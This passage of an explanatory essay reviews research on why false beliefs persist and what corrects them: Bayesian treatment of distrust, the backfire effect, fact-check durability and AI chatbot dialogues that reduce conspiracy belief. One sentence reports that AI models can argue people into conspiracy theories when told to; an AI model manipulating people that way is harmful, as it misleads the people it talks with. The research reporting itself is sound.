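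A result from Stagnaro and colleagues counts against Davies. They asked people in advance what they believed about the topic, and allowing for those answers reduced the political gap only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Davies could reply that background beliefs the researchers did not measure explain the rest. He may be right, but this makes his hypothesis hard to test, and he admits that experiments can barely distinguish the effects of background beliefs from motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) also includes the problem of distinguishing motivated reasoning from other sources of bias among the field's open questions.

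Davies thinks that supplying missing background information may not end a disagreement, because people easily talk past each other. A doctor who says "vaccines work" may mean that COVID vaccines keep people out of hospital. A patient who thinks that a vaccine is supposed to prevent infection, and who caught COVID after having one, will take the claim to be false. The doctor may then conclude that the patient is beyond reason, when she has only misunderstood him. Davies worries about this mistake because people who think the public cannot respond to reasons are more easily drawn to epistemic paternalism.

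### Trusting the wrong sources

In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Levy (2022) argues that people generally reach bad beliefs by responding to their evidence as they should. By a "bad belief" he means one that conflicts with the view of the recognised experts even though that view, or the evidence for it, is widely available. On this view, people with bad beliefs are like a tourist who reads her map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

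Levy's argument depends on what he calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and what other people make of it. Almost nobody has checked for themselves that vaccines are safe. People who accept it defer to doctors, and people who reject it defer to someone else. Both groups choose whom to trust by cues such as apparent expertise, how many people agree, and whether the speaker seems to share their values. Levy thinks these cues are sensible, but that others have polluted the environment in which people use them, for instance by appearing more expert than they are. He would rather clean up that environment than focus on teaching individuals to reason better.

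On this view, many anti-vaccine beliefs are not irrational, because they fit the evidence their holders have. That is plausible for a mother who hears the same thing from her friends, her midwife and her favourite website, but less plausible for Jane. Unlike the tourist, who has no reason to suspect her map, Jane knows that most doctors think her friends are wrong. She can reasonably trust her friends over the doctors only if she has grounds to think the doctors less reliable, and the fact that her friends share her values does not make them knowledgeable about autism.

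The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule had offered a similar diagnosis of conspiracy believers in *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures* (2009). They argued that most of these people suffer from a "crippled epistemology" rather than mental illness. The phrase, borrowed from the political scientist Russell Hardin, means that they know very few things and most of those are wrong. Members of a small group hear the same arguments repeatedly and grow more confident. As the group becomes more extreme, the doubters leave and fewer people remain to object.

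Sunstein and Vermeule thought that conspiracy beliefs are self-sealing, so that believers can treat even an official denial as confirmation. They reasoned from general research on groups and did not run experiments on conspiracy believers, so their paper cannot show how many believers think this way.

### How distrust cancels evidence

We can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much distrust it takes to neutralise a denial. Suppose again that Jane is 80% sure that vaccines cause autism, so her odds are 4 to 1. A health agency announces that they do not. Jane thinks the agency may be captured, meaning that drug companies control it. A captured agency would deny the link whatever the facts, while an honest one would tell the truth.

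If vaccines do not cause autism, Jane should expect the agency to deny the link whether it is honest or captured, so the probability of a denial is 1. If they do, she should expect a denial only if the agency is captured. The likelihood ratio for her claim is therefore the probability she gives to capture. If she thinks there is a 90% chance the agency is honest, the ratio is 0.1 and her confidence falls from 80% to about 29%, as it would after a large study that she trusted. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance the agency is honest, the ratio is 0.8 and her confidence falls only to about 76%.

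The same announcement also lowers Jane's trust in the agency. In the second calculation, she started with a 20% chance that it was honest. She still thinks the claim is probably true, so she takes the denial as evidence that the agency is captured, and her estimate that it is honest drops to about 5%. Repeating the announcement changes nothing, because an honest agency and a captured one would both repeat it.

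More denials can help if she judges each source separately. If ten agencies in ten countries deny the claim, and each has an independent 20% chance of being honest, her confidence falls from 80% to about 30%. But suppose her theory is that vaccines cause autism and that the drug companies have captured everyone who might reveal it. Each denial is then certain whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 80% however many she hears.

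Two people can therefore hear the same true statement, both update correctly, and end up at 29% and 80%. Shaffer's Jane is attached to her group, but a Jane without that attachment would get the same result if she had the same opinion of drug companies. Someone who saw only her response to the announcement could not tell whether she was motivated by her attachment or just distrustful.

Jane's theory requires both that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies control agencies, universities and journals in many countries. Two claims together are never more probable than either alone, which should have lowered her confidence in the theory from the start. To be 80% sure of the whole theory, she needs strong evidence of the cover-up as well as of the harm.

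### Ignoring arguments one cannot judge

Some people decline to accept arguments even from speakers they have no reason to distrust. Scott Alexander, who defended debate as an asymmetric weapon, also defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to them. After reading several such authors, whose theories contradicted one another, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was no guide to what was true on subjects like this.

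His reasoning fits the same arithmetic. If a skilled advocate could make a false claim sound just as convincing to Jane as a true one, a convincing argument would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should ignore it. Suppose instead that she is a slightly better judge, and arguments convince her of nine in ten true claims and eight in ten false ones. A convincing case that vaccines are harmless would then lower her confidence that they are harmful from 80% to 78%. Argument would be worth heeding if, on the kind of question at issue, listeners of her ability were convinced of true claims much more often than false ones.

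Alexander thinks that most people are right to be wary in this way, and that clever people who act on every argument they cannot refute can end up as cranks or fanatics. An ordinary person cornered by a fluent salesman or a recruiter for a sect does well to leave without agreeing, even if the argument sounds good. Alexander gives no data on how many people follow such a policy. The policy also protects whatever a person believed first, so it protects Jane's beliefs as much as her doctor's. He acknowledges that a society needs some people who take strange arguments seriously.

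The usual advice to someone who cannot judge the arguments is to follow the experts, which works when the experts and the official bodies agree. A parent who consults the World Health Organization and the CDC about autism today gets conflicting answers, and has to find another way to decide which to trust.

### Evidence the listener can check

Distrust and prudence can explain why Jane is unmoved by claims she has to take on someone else's word, but not why she is unmoved by what she can see for herself.

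Suppose she is 90% sure that vaccine manufacturers conceal every serious side effect. Her brother asks her to look at the manufacturer's leaflet for the MMR vaccine, and she finds fever seizures on the list. She does not have to trust her brother or the company, because the evidence is simply that the entry is there. If she thinks a company that discloses harms is four times as likely to print such an entry as one that hides them, her odds on concealment fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and her confidence in it to about 69%. The leaflet does not address whether vaccines cause autism. But she had given the studies a likelihood ratio of 1 because she believed in a cover-up, so once she doubts the cover-up, she begins to count the studies as evidence.

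She can still rescue the theory by saying that companies admit to small harms to hide large ones. That version fits the leaflet, but she made it up after reading the leaflet and has no evidence for it either.

Both conversions that Dutilh Novaes describes involved evidence the believer could check. Phelps-Roper could open her own Bible and see whether her opponents had quoted it correctly. Derek Black, the young white nationalist, brought some twelve studies on race and IQ to his arguments with fellow students. By his account, they answered with about 150 newer and better ones. They also explained the statistics, so he could judge both sides' studies. He dropped his claims one at a time. Both believers had also come to respect the people arguing with them, so neither case shows that checkable evidence would have been enough by itself.

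The method is limited in the vaccine dispute because Jane can check a leaflet or a quotation but has to rely on other people's studies about autism.

### The flood that did not come

A famous study seemed to show that even evidence anyone can check may fail to change a belief. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed that she received messages from beings in space, predicted that a flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter placed observers in the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers appeared, Martin relayed a new message that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts.

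Festinger argued that people who have given up jobs and reputations for a belief find it painful to admit that it was false, a discomfort he called cognitive dissonance. They can ease it by persuading others, since a belief seems more credible when more people share it. *When Prophecy Fails* became a standard illustration of the idea, and a standard reason to think that refuting committed believers only strengthens their belief.

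In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared *When Prophecy Fails* with newspapers of the time and archival records, including Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan opened to researchers in early 2025. He concluded that Martin recanted, the group broke up and the attempts to win converts stopped, which is nearly the opposite of what the book reports.

Kelly also found that the researchers had shaped the events they described. According to *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion that reproduces part of his abstract, they fabricated psychic messages and interfered in a child welfare investigation. Riecken, whom the group called "Brother Henry", posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Even if some members became more fervent that night, they may have been responding to him.

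The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings overturn the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory also rests on decades of laboratory experiments, which evidence from an archive in Michigan cannot refute. But on Kelly's account, most of Martin's followers, the best-known example of believers defying a plain refutation, gave up their belief. The prophecy was unusually easy to refute because it named a date and an event that nobody could miss, whereas the belief that vaccines cause autism includes no such prediction.

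## What corrections and fact-checks change

Most experiments since 2010 have found that corrections move people towards the evidence, but only part of the way, and that much of the change soon fades. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) had reported that conservatives were more likely to believe that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction if they had read that it had none. This was the original "backfire effect", and it gave people who doubted that facts could correct beliefs a more recent study to cite than *When Prophecy Fails*.

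### A correction that seemed to backfire

In autumn 2005 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story about a campaign speech. In the speech, President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, picked at random, got a longer version that also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them just before the 2003 invasion.

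All the students then rated a statement that Iraq had possessed the weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them right before American forces arrived. Among conservatives, 32% agreed after the short version and 64% after the version with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

The experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the gap would have disappeared if about four of them had answered differently. The statement was also an odd choice for a test because it is hard to disprove. If Saddam hid his weapons, investigators would find none. A student who trusted Bush and learned from the story that no weapons had been found may have concluded that Saddam must have hidden them.

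Nyhan and Reifler suggested another explanation, that people mentally argue against an unwelcome correction and recall so many reasons for their original view that they end up more convinced of it. They doubted that distrust of the press was enough to explain this, because a reader who distrusts a report should just ignore it. The likelihood ratio is consistent with their doubt, since distrust alone can at most bring the ratio to 1, which leaves the reader's belief unchanged. To become more confident, a reader would have to think that newspapers are more likely to deny a claim when it is true than when it is false.

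The following spring Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students, a simpler story and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. It made no difference whether the story appeared to come from the *New York Times* or from Fox News. They could not say why the result had reversed, but the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, and the new question left less room for counterargument.

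### The search for more backfires

The finding soon became famous in a much stronger form. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, quotes ABC News's summary that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs. He points out that he and Reifler had found a backfire effect in only two of five experiments.

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) describes their five experiments, in which more than 10,000 people read misleading statements by Democratic and Republican politicians on 52 topics, with or without a correction. No correction backfired, and the corrections significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

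In an earlier draft, which covered 36 topics and 8,100 people, Wood and Porter reported one correction that backfired. According to Poynter (2016), it again concerned Iraq's weapons, and the effect disappeared when they phrased the correction more simply. This suggests that the original experiment's result had more to do with its wording than with the psychology of conservatives.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found no backfire in three large experiments, even in conditions that should have encouraged it. Nyhan himself now considers the effect extremely rare. These experiments compare group averages, so a few people like Jane Novax could have become more stubborn while the rest became more accurate. But the risk of backfire is no longer a good reason for her doctor not to mention the studies.

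### Whether science is an exception

In a 2023 meta-analysis, the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled the results of earlier studies on false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". If they are right, correcting myths about vaccines may not work.

Chan and Albarracín's conclusion depends on how they defined success. Suppose parents' average belief in a false claim about a vaccine is 20 out of 100. An article supporting the claim raises it to 60, and a correction then lowers it to 40. Chan and Albarracín call the 20-point drop the correction effect, and the 20 points still left from the article misinformation persistence. They gave persistence a minus sign and averaged the two kinds of result. For these parents the average would be zero, even though the correction reversed half of the increase.

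Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in a formal reanalysis, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in their coding of the data and corrected the article, so two sets of figures are in circulation. The original figures, which appear in a preprint of *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, come from 205 results, and the corrected ones come from 245.

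| Results in the average | Version of the data | Effect size (95% range, where given) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and persistence together | Original, 2023 | 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.43) |
| Correction and persistence together | Corrected, 2025 | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) |
| Correction alone, as Chan and Albarracín calculate it | Corrected, 2025 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) |
| Correction alone, as Simmons calculates it | Corrected, 2025 | 0.48 |
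| Persistence alone, as Simmons calculates it | Corrected, 2025 | −0.39 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who saw a correction believed the false claim less than the average person who saw only the misinformation. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, re-ran the original analysis and got the same main results, though some of their further checks gave different answers. The critics dispute what the average means, not how it was calculated.

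In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) say they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs, and that "debunking" a claim usually means more than weakening belief in it. They also had a practical reason for pooling the two effects, since only 28% of the experiments measured both and studying either one alone would have meant discarding data.

Their best argument concerns missing studies. The published correction effects looked as if researchers had not published failed corrections, and the persistence results looked as if they had held back cases where little misinformation survived. Pooling the two sets of results made the distribution more symmetrical.

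This is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but a weaker reason to trust 0.11. Even if the two biases cancel out, the average still mixes what corrections achieved with what they failed to correct, and it depends on how many researchers happened to measure each. Simmons advises readers not to cite any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differ so much.

The two sides nearly agree on the main point. Chan and Albarracín say they never suggested that corrections have no effect, only that the effect is small. They found that corrections worked better when they were detailed, and worse on health topics and politically polarised ones, and the vaccine claim is both. The two sides still disagree about how other researchers have read the 2023 article. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing it used it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation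 do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 and counted six.

### How long a correction lasts

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the correction. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, went back to their participants later. They ran eight experiments with a total of 17,629 people in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. They used 21 false claims then spreading and PolitiFact's fact-check articles about them. For each claim, some participants saw nothing, some saw the misinformation, and some saw the misinformation followed by the fact-check. All participants then rated how sure they were that the claim was true or false, on a scale from 0 to 100.

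The misinformation raised belief in the false claims by 4.3 points on average, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both therefore ended up about 6 points more accurate than people who saw neither. The fact-checks had a significant effect in 20 of 24 tests and backfired in none. Both parties' supporters became more accurate, but Democrats moved further than Republicans when the false claim suited their own side. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have seen such claims more often beforehand, or may have trusted PolitiFact less.

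*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of the effect remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, though the margin of error for the second figure is so wide that the true value could be zero. The published article had given 66% and 50%, which were left over from an earlier version of the analysis. A copying mistake in the code had also made the two-week result look statistically significant.

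Only six of the claims had a follow-up after more than two weeks, and just one of those corrections still had a clear effect. It concerned a claim that Trump had said "Good" about separating children from their parents, and its effect had hardly faded.

The 34% estimate is nevertheless close to what others have found. Coppock and colleagues cite a three-country study in which 40% of the effect remained after two weeks, and a ten-country study on COVID-19 in which 39% did. They also cite a study in the United States and Britain in which corrections about COVID-19 had no lasting effect. A reasonable guess is that a typical fact-check loses about half its effect in a week and more than half in two, with wide variation between claims.

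Forgetting probably explains some of this. Nyhan puts more weight on what people hear afterwards from politicians and media they trust. In April 2011 President Obama released his long-form birth certificate, about as clear a refutation as anyone could offer of the claim that he was born abroad. More Americans then accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to where it started. The people who spread the rumour could repeat it every week after that single correction.

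Fact-checks also miss most of the people who need them. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election. Among people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site, only 3% also read the fact-check. If a fact-check lowers each reader's belief in a false claim by 10 points but reaches only 3% of the people who saw the claim, average belief in that group falls by 0.3 points. A pollster will see no change, even though an experimenter who shows everyone the correction will measure a 10-point drop. So the persistence of so many false beliefs does not show that people reject corrections.

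### Beliefs change more than loyalties

Coppock and colleagues also asked participants how warmly they felt towards the people and organisations in the claims, again on a scale from 0 to 100. The original analysis included people who never saw the claim in question, which diluted the effect to less than a quarter of a point. The errata give corrected figures of a 0.80-point rise after a fact-check and a 0.74-point fall after misinformation. Beliefs therefore moved about thirteen times as much as feelings.

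Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested whether fact-checks of Donald Trump reduced his support in 2016. In his speech at the Republican convention, Trump had described crime as rising, although it had fallen steeply since the early 1990s. In September the researchers showed a news story about the speech to two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people. Some versions added a fact-check based on FBI statistics. Others also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the statistics and, in one version, said the FBI could not be trusted.

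In the smaller sample, Trump supporters who saw no fact-check rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase. Those who read the fact-check averaged 3.31. The average was 3.62 among those who also saw Manafort's denial and 3.65 among those who saw both the denial and his attack on the FBI, so his statements weakened the correction but did not cancel it.

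The same Trump supporters rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check, even though their beliefs moved towards the FBI's figures. As in the calculation about Jane and the health agency, a speaker can change people's beliefs while losing their trust.

None of this affected how Trump's supporters felt about him. Nyhan and colleagues got a similar result on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump said thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A fact-check with the official employment figures made beliefs more accurate among both candidates' supporters. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the fact-check were a little less likely than those who hadn't to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

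This is consistent with sound reasoning. A voter can accept that crime has fallen and still prefer Trump's views on taxes or judges, and she may assume that every candidate exaggerates. The correction gave her evidence only about crime, and she changed that belief. A fact-check therefore has a good chance of correcting a false claim, but anyone who hopes to defeat the politician who made it needs other arguments.

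### Two dozen corrections instead of one

Many Republicans believe that fraud decides US elections, and several attempts to change their minds with facts have failed. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues review three in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026). In one, fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections. In another, people accepted corrections of specific claims about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona but kept their general view of election fraud. In the third, California voters who received letters about the protections for postal ballots were no more likely to vote.

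One explanation is that party loyalty makes Republicans immune to evidence on this subject. Another is that the corrections were too small. Someone who has heard of twenty suspicious incidents and learns that one never happened still has nineteen left, so it is reasonable for her general opinion to change very little.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by supplying far more evidence. In the four days before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. One had about 24 short modules on election security, including ballot custody and non-citizen voting. It rebutted false claims from both parties, such as the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote counts in 2016. The other course explained the three branches of government. Both had quizzes, note-taking tools and an AI assistant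 to answer questions. Everyone taking a course got the same lessons, unlike in the personalised dialogues other researchers have used. Participants earned $8.85 on average, part of which depended on correct quiz answers. Their pay did not depend on changing their beliefs.

The course on elections raised general confidence in US elections by 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in the 2020 result by 10.9 points, compared with the other course. The gains were about 15 points among people who started below the midpoint. Participants also became 8.5 points more confident about the coming 2024 election, which the lessons did not discuss.

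These gains are about the same size as the 10.5 points that a single PolitiFact article produced. But PolitiFact's readers only became less convinced of one false claim, while the people who took the course revised a general opinion that single corrections had not changed. This fits the idea that the earlier corrections were too small. It is hard to reconcile with immunity, as is the finding that people who knew more about politics changed their minds more. Under Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, we would expect the best-equipped partisans to resist most.

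Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the advantage had shrunk to 3.6 points for elections in general and 3.4 for the 2020 result. These were 38% and 32% of the original gains, similar to what researchers have found for brief fact-checks. The true proportion may be a little higher, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that anyone who did not return had reverted to their old opinion. The course seems to have made the correction broader but not longer-lasting.

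The experiment had no group that took only two or three modules, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of facts from the effects of the payments, the quizzes or the assistant. People who learned more, judging by the final test, also changed their beliefs more, but the researchers had no control over how much each person learned.

The payments also got people's attention, which Dutilh Novaes treats as the first problem in any attempt to persuade. Before assigning anyone to a course, the researchers had excluded 263 people, some because they did not want to take part in a long study. Stagnaro and colleagues acknowledge that those who stayed may have been more open to new information than the average Republican voter, and they do not claim that the course could be offered to a whole electorate.

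## What tailored argument does to committed believers

A fact-check gives every reader the same answer, but people who share a conspiracy theory often believe it for different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked 112 Americans why they believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians. Of the claims they offered in support, 60% were ones that nobody else in the group made. Answering them all would take a great deal of knowledge.

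Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a relevant reply to almost any such claim. Since 2024, psychologists have used them to test whether committed believers respond to arguments that address their own reasons.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) set the pattern for this research. A participant who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings, for example, describes the theory in his own words and explains what convinced him, such as the flag seeming to wave although the Moon has no air. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses his answer into one sentence, and he rates how sure he is that the sentence is true, from 0 to 100.

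The survey software then assigns him at random to one of two conversations. In one, the AI receives his reasons, his rating and instructions to persuade him that the theory is wrong. It might tell him that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. In the other, it discusses an unrelated topic with him, such as whether cats are better than dogs. After three exchanges, which take about eight minutes, he rates the same sentence again. He knows throughout that he is talking to an AI.

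In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Believers in both experiments lost about 20% of their initial confidence. PolitiFact's articles had lowered belief by a similar 10.5 points, but among readers who weren't selected for believing the claim. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's statements and rated 127 true and one misleading.

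The change also lasted. Belief remained about the same ten days and two months later, whereas a typical fact-check loses more than half its effect in two weeks. About 14% of participants did not return, but even if all of them had gone back to their old beliefs, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points. Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because people had seriously considered the arguments.

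In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about errors in the study, which it had published. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the rules for screening participants differed between the article and the analysis, and that a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

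That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected data include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the reduction in belief is still about 20% and still present after two months. The more precise figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction, so the final ones may differ slightly.

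### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments left open why the conversations worked. Participants may have deferred to a machine they considered neutral, liked its politeness, or been overwhelmed by the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature at a time. It analysed 1,290 believers in one experiment, whose initial belief ratings averaged about 82, and 903 in another, whose ratings averaged about 81.

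| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing: the AI argued with facts, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| First | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| First | Told the AI to be brief, which halved the number of words | 13.8 |
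| First | Asked for the first rating before people set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | Left people's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| First | Told the AI to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Nothing: the AI argued with facts, as in 2024 | 14.6 |
| Second | Replaced the conversation with a single tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Replaced it with a conversation about something irrelevant | 1.4 |

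The original method had a weakness, because the sentence that people rated could include evidence for the belief as well as the belief itself. Suppose the sentence reads "Vaccines cause autism, as leaked company emails prove". A believer who learns that the emails are fake should give it a lower rating, even if she still blames vaccines. When the researchers left such details out of the sentence, belief fell at least as much, so people were not just conceding a detail.

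Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its opening message asked people to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief may not be an effect of the conversation, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about cats or firefighters in the second experiment.

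Most people whose belief weakened said that facts and logic had persuaded them. This fits the experimental result, but people sometimes misjudge what changed their minds.

The ban removed facts, sources and logical arguments together, so the experiment cannot show which matters most. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences reliably. If the AI's apparent neutrality had contributed three of the 10.9 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. They can conclude that a large effect does not require neutrality, politeness or length, but not that these features have no effect.

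The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). So Jane Novax's brother might do nearly as well with one letter as with an evening of arguing, if he knew her reasons and had good answers to them.

### How many people changed their minds

Because individual changes can differ widely from the average, *Just the Facts* also counts the people who began above the midpoint of the scale, on the "true" side, and ended below it. Of those who had the original conversation, 16.5% did so in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second, compared with 1.5% of those who had an irrelevant conversation and 5.7% of those who talked to an AI that could not use facts or reasoning.

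Defenders of free discussion assume that people can generally tell better arguments from worse ones. If following an argument means accepting its conclusion, these results contradict the further claim that most people follow good arguments. More than three-quarters of the believers were still not on the "false" side after the conversation. In the second experiment the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain".

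A small majority followed the argument, if following it means moving in its direction. The researchers coded explanations from 1,058 people in the first experiment who received facts and arguments. Of these, 584 lowered their rating and 474 kept or raised it. Some of the 584 would probably have given a slightly lower rating the second time even without the facts and arguments.

A partial change of belief can be reasonable. By Bayes' theorem, someone whose confidence falls from 80.5% to 65.9% has treated what she heard as about half as likely if her theory is true as if it is false. To fall below 50%, she would have to treat it as less than a quarter as likely. She might reasonably stop at the first ratio if she can't check the AI's claims on the spot and suspects that other believers could answer them. But that would be much too cautious a response to the evidence for the Moon landings.

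The experiments also gave these participants either good arguments or none. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models can argue people into conspiracy theories when researchers tell them to, so someone who responds to evidence may respond to misleading evidence too.

### Whether group loyalty blocks the argument

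If Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition is right, believers should resist argument most when their friends share the belief or when it matters a great deal to them. *Just the Facts* offers only weak support for this. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an irrelevant one did, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. For beliefs that people rated very important to their view of the world, the effect was 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for less important ones. Both differences fit Kahan's theory, but neither was statistically significant.

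The 2024 study found that the effect shrank as a theory became more important to the believer, but people who called their theory extremely important still moved by 5.8 points. Attachment to a belief probably weakens an argument's effect without eliminating it.

These results are harder to reconcile with Sunstein and Vermeule's account of conspiracy beliefs as self-sealing, meaning that believers dismiss rebuttals as part of the cover-up. If most believers had dismissed every rebuttal this way, the average ratings would hardly have moved. But some of the 474 people who kept or raised their ratings may have done this.

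Jane might be one of these committed believers, since she already knows what the vaccine studies found and thinks they are fakes. A tailored argument could challenge her belief in a cover-up, which another study could not do. In one conversation about the Moon landings, the AI pointed out that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for more than 50 years. A believer can assess that argument without trusting NASA. Jane could similarly ask herself whether researchers in many countries could all be faking their results and keeping it secret.

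Trust in AI still matters somewhat. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that the effect grew by about two points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. Even people with low trust moved by nearly 11 points.

### New rumours and old prejudices

An argument based on evidence should be weakest when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people who suspected a conspiracy after the first shooting and 1,042 after the second. Some discussed their suspicion with an AI, some read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, and some discussed cats and dogs.

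In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the cats-and-dogs control did, roughly half the effect on older theories. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after Kirk's death. The list did not argue against anyone's theory, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of tailoring, but it does suggest that publishing the known facts alone achieves little.

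Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied less on facts in those conversations. It more often stressed how much was unknown and encouraged people to wait for credible sources. Nobody could yet prove there was no plot, but people who were confident of one had gone far beyond the evidence, so becoming less confident still counts as a correction.

In 34 conversations after Kirk's assassination, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. Seven of these were with believers whose answers the researchers analysed, and leaving out those seven did not substantively change the immediate results.

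The evidence is mixed on whether arguing with the AI made people warier of later conspiracy theories. When a second man tried to kill Trump two months after the first, people who had argued with the AI had about half the other participants' odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. But after the Kirk experiment, those who had argued with the AI were as suspicious as the others about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

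Antisemitic conspiracy theories pose a different difficulty because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one. Discussing the theory with an AI lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an irrelevant conversation did, about the same effect as in the 2024 study. The effect was smaller among people who believed the most antisemitic theories.

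Another group read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did. This is good evidence that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because anyone who read the statement could guess what the researchers hoped for, yet few changed their ratings much.

Feelings towards Jews did not improve on average, but they improved by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who had begun with an unfavourable view. A month later, a direct comparison of this subgroup with the other groups no longer showed a significant difference. As with the fact-checks of Trump, people's beliefs changed more easily than their feelings.

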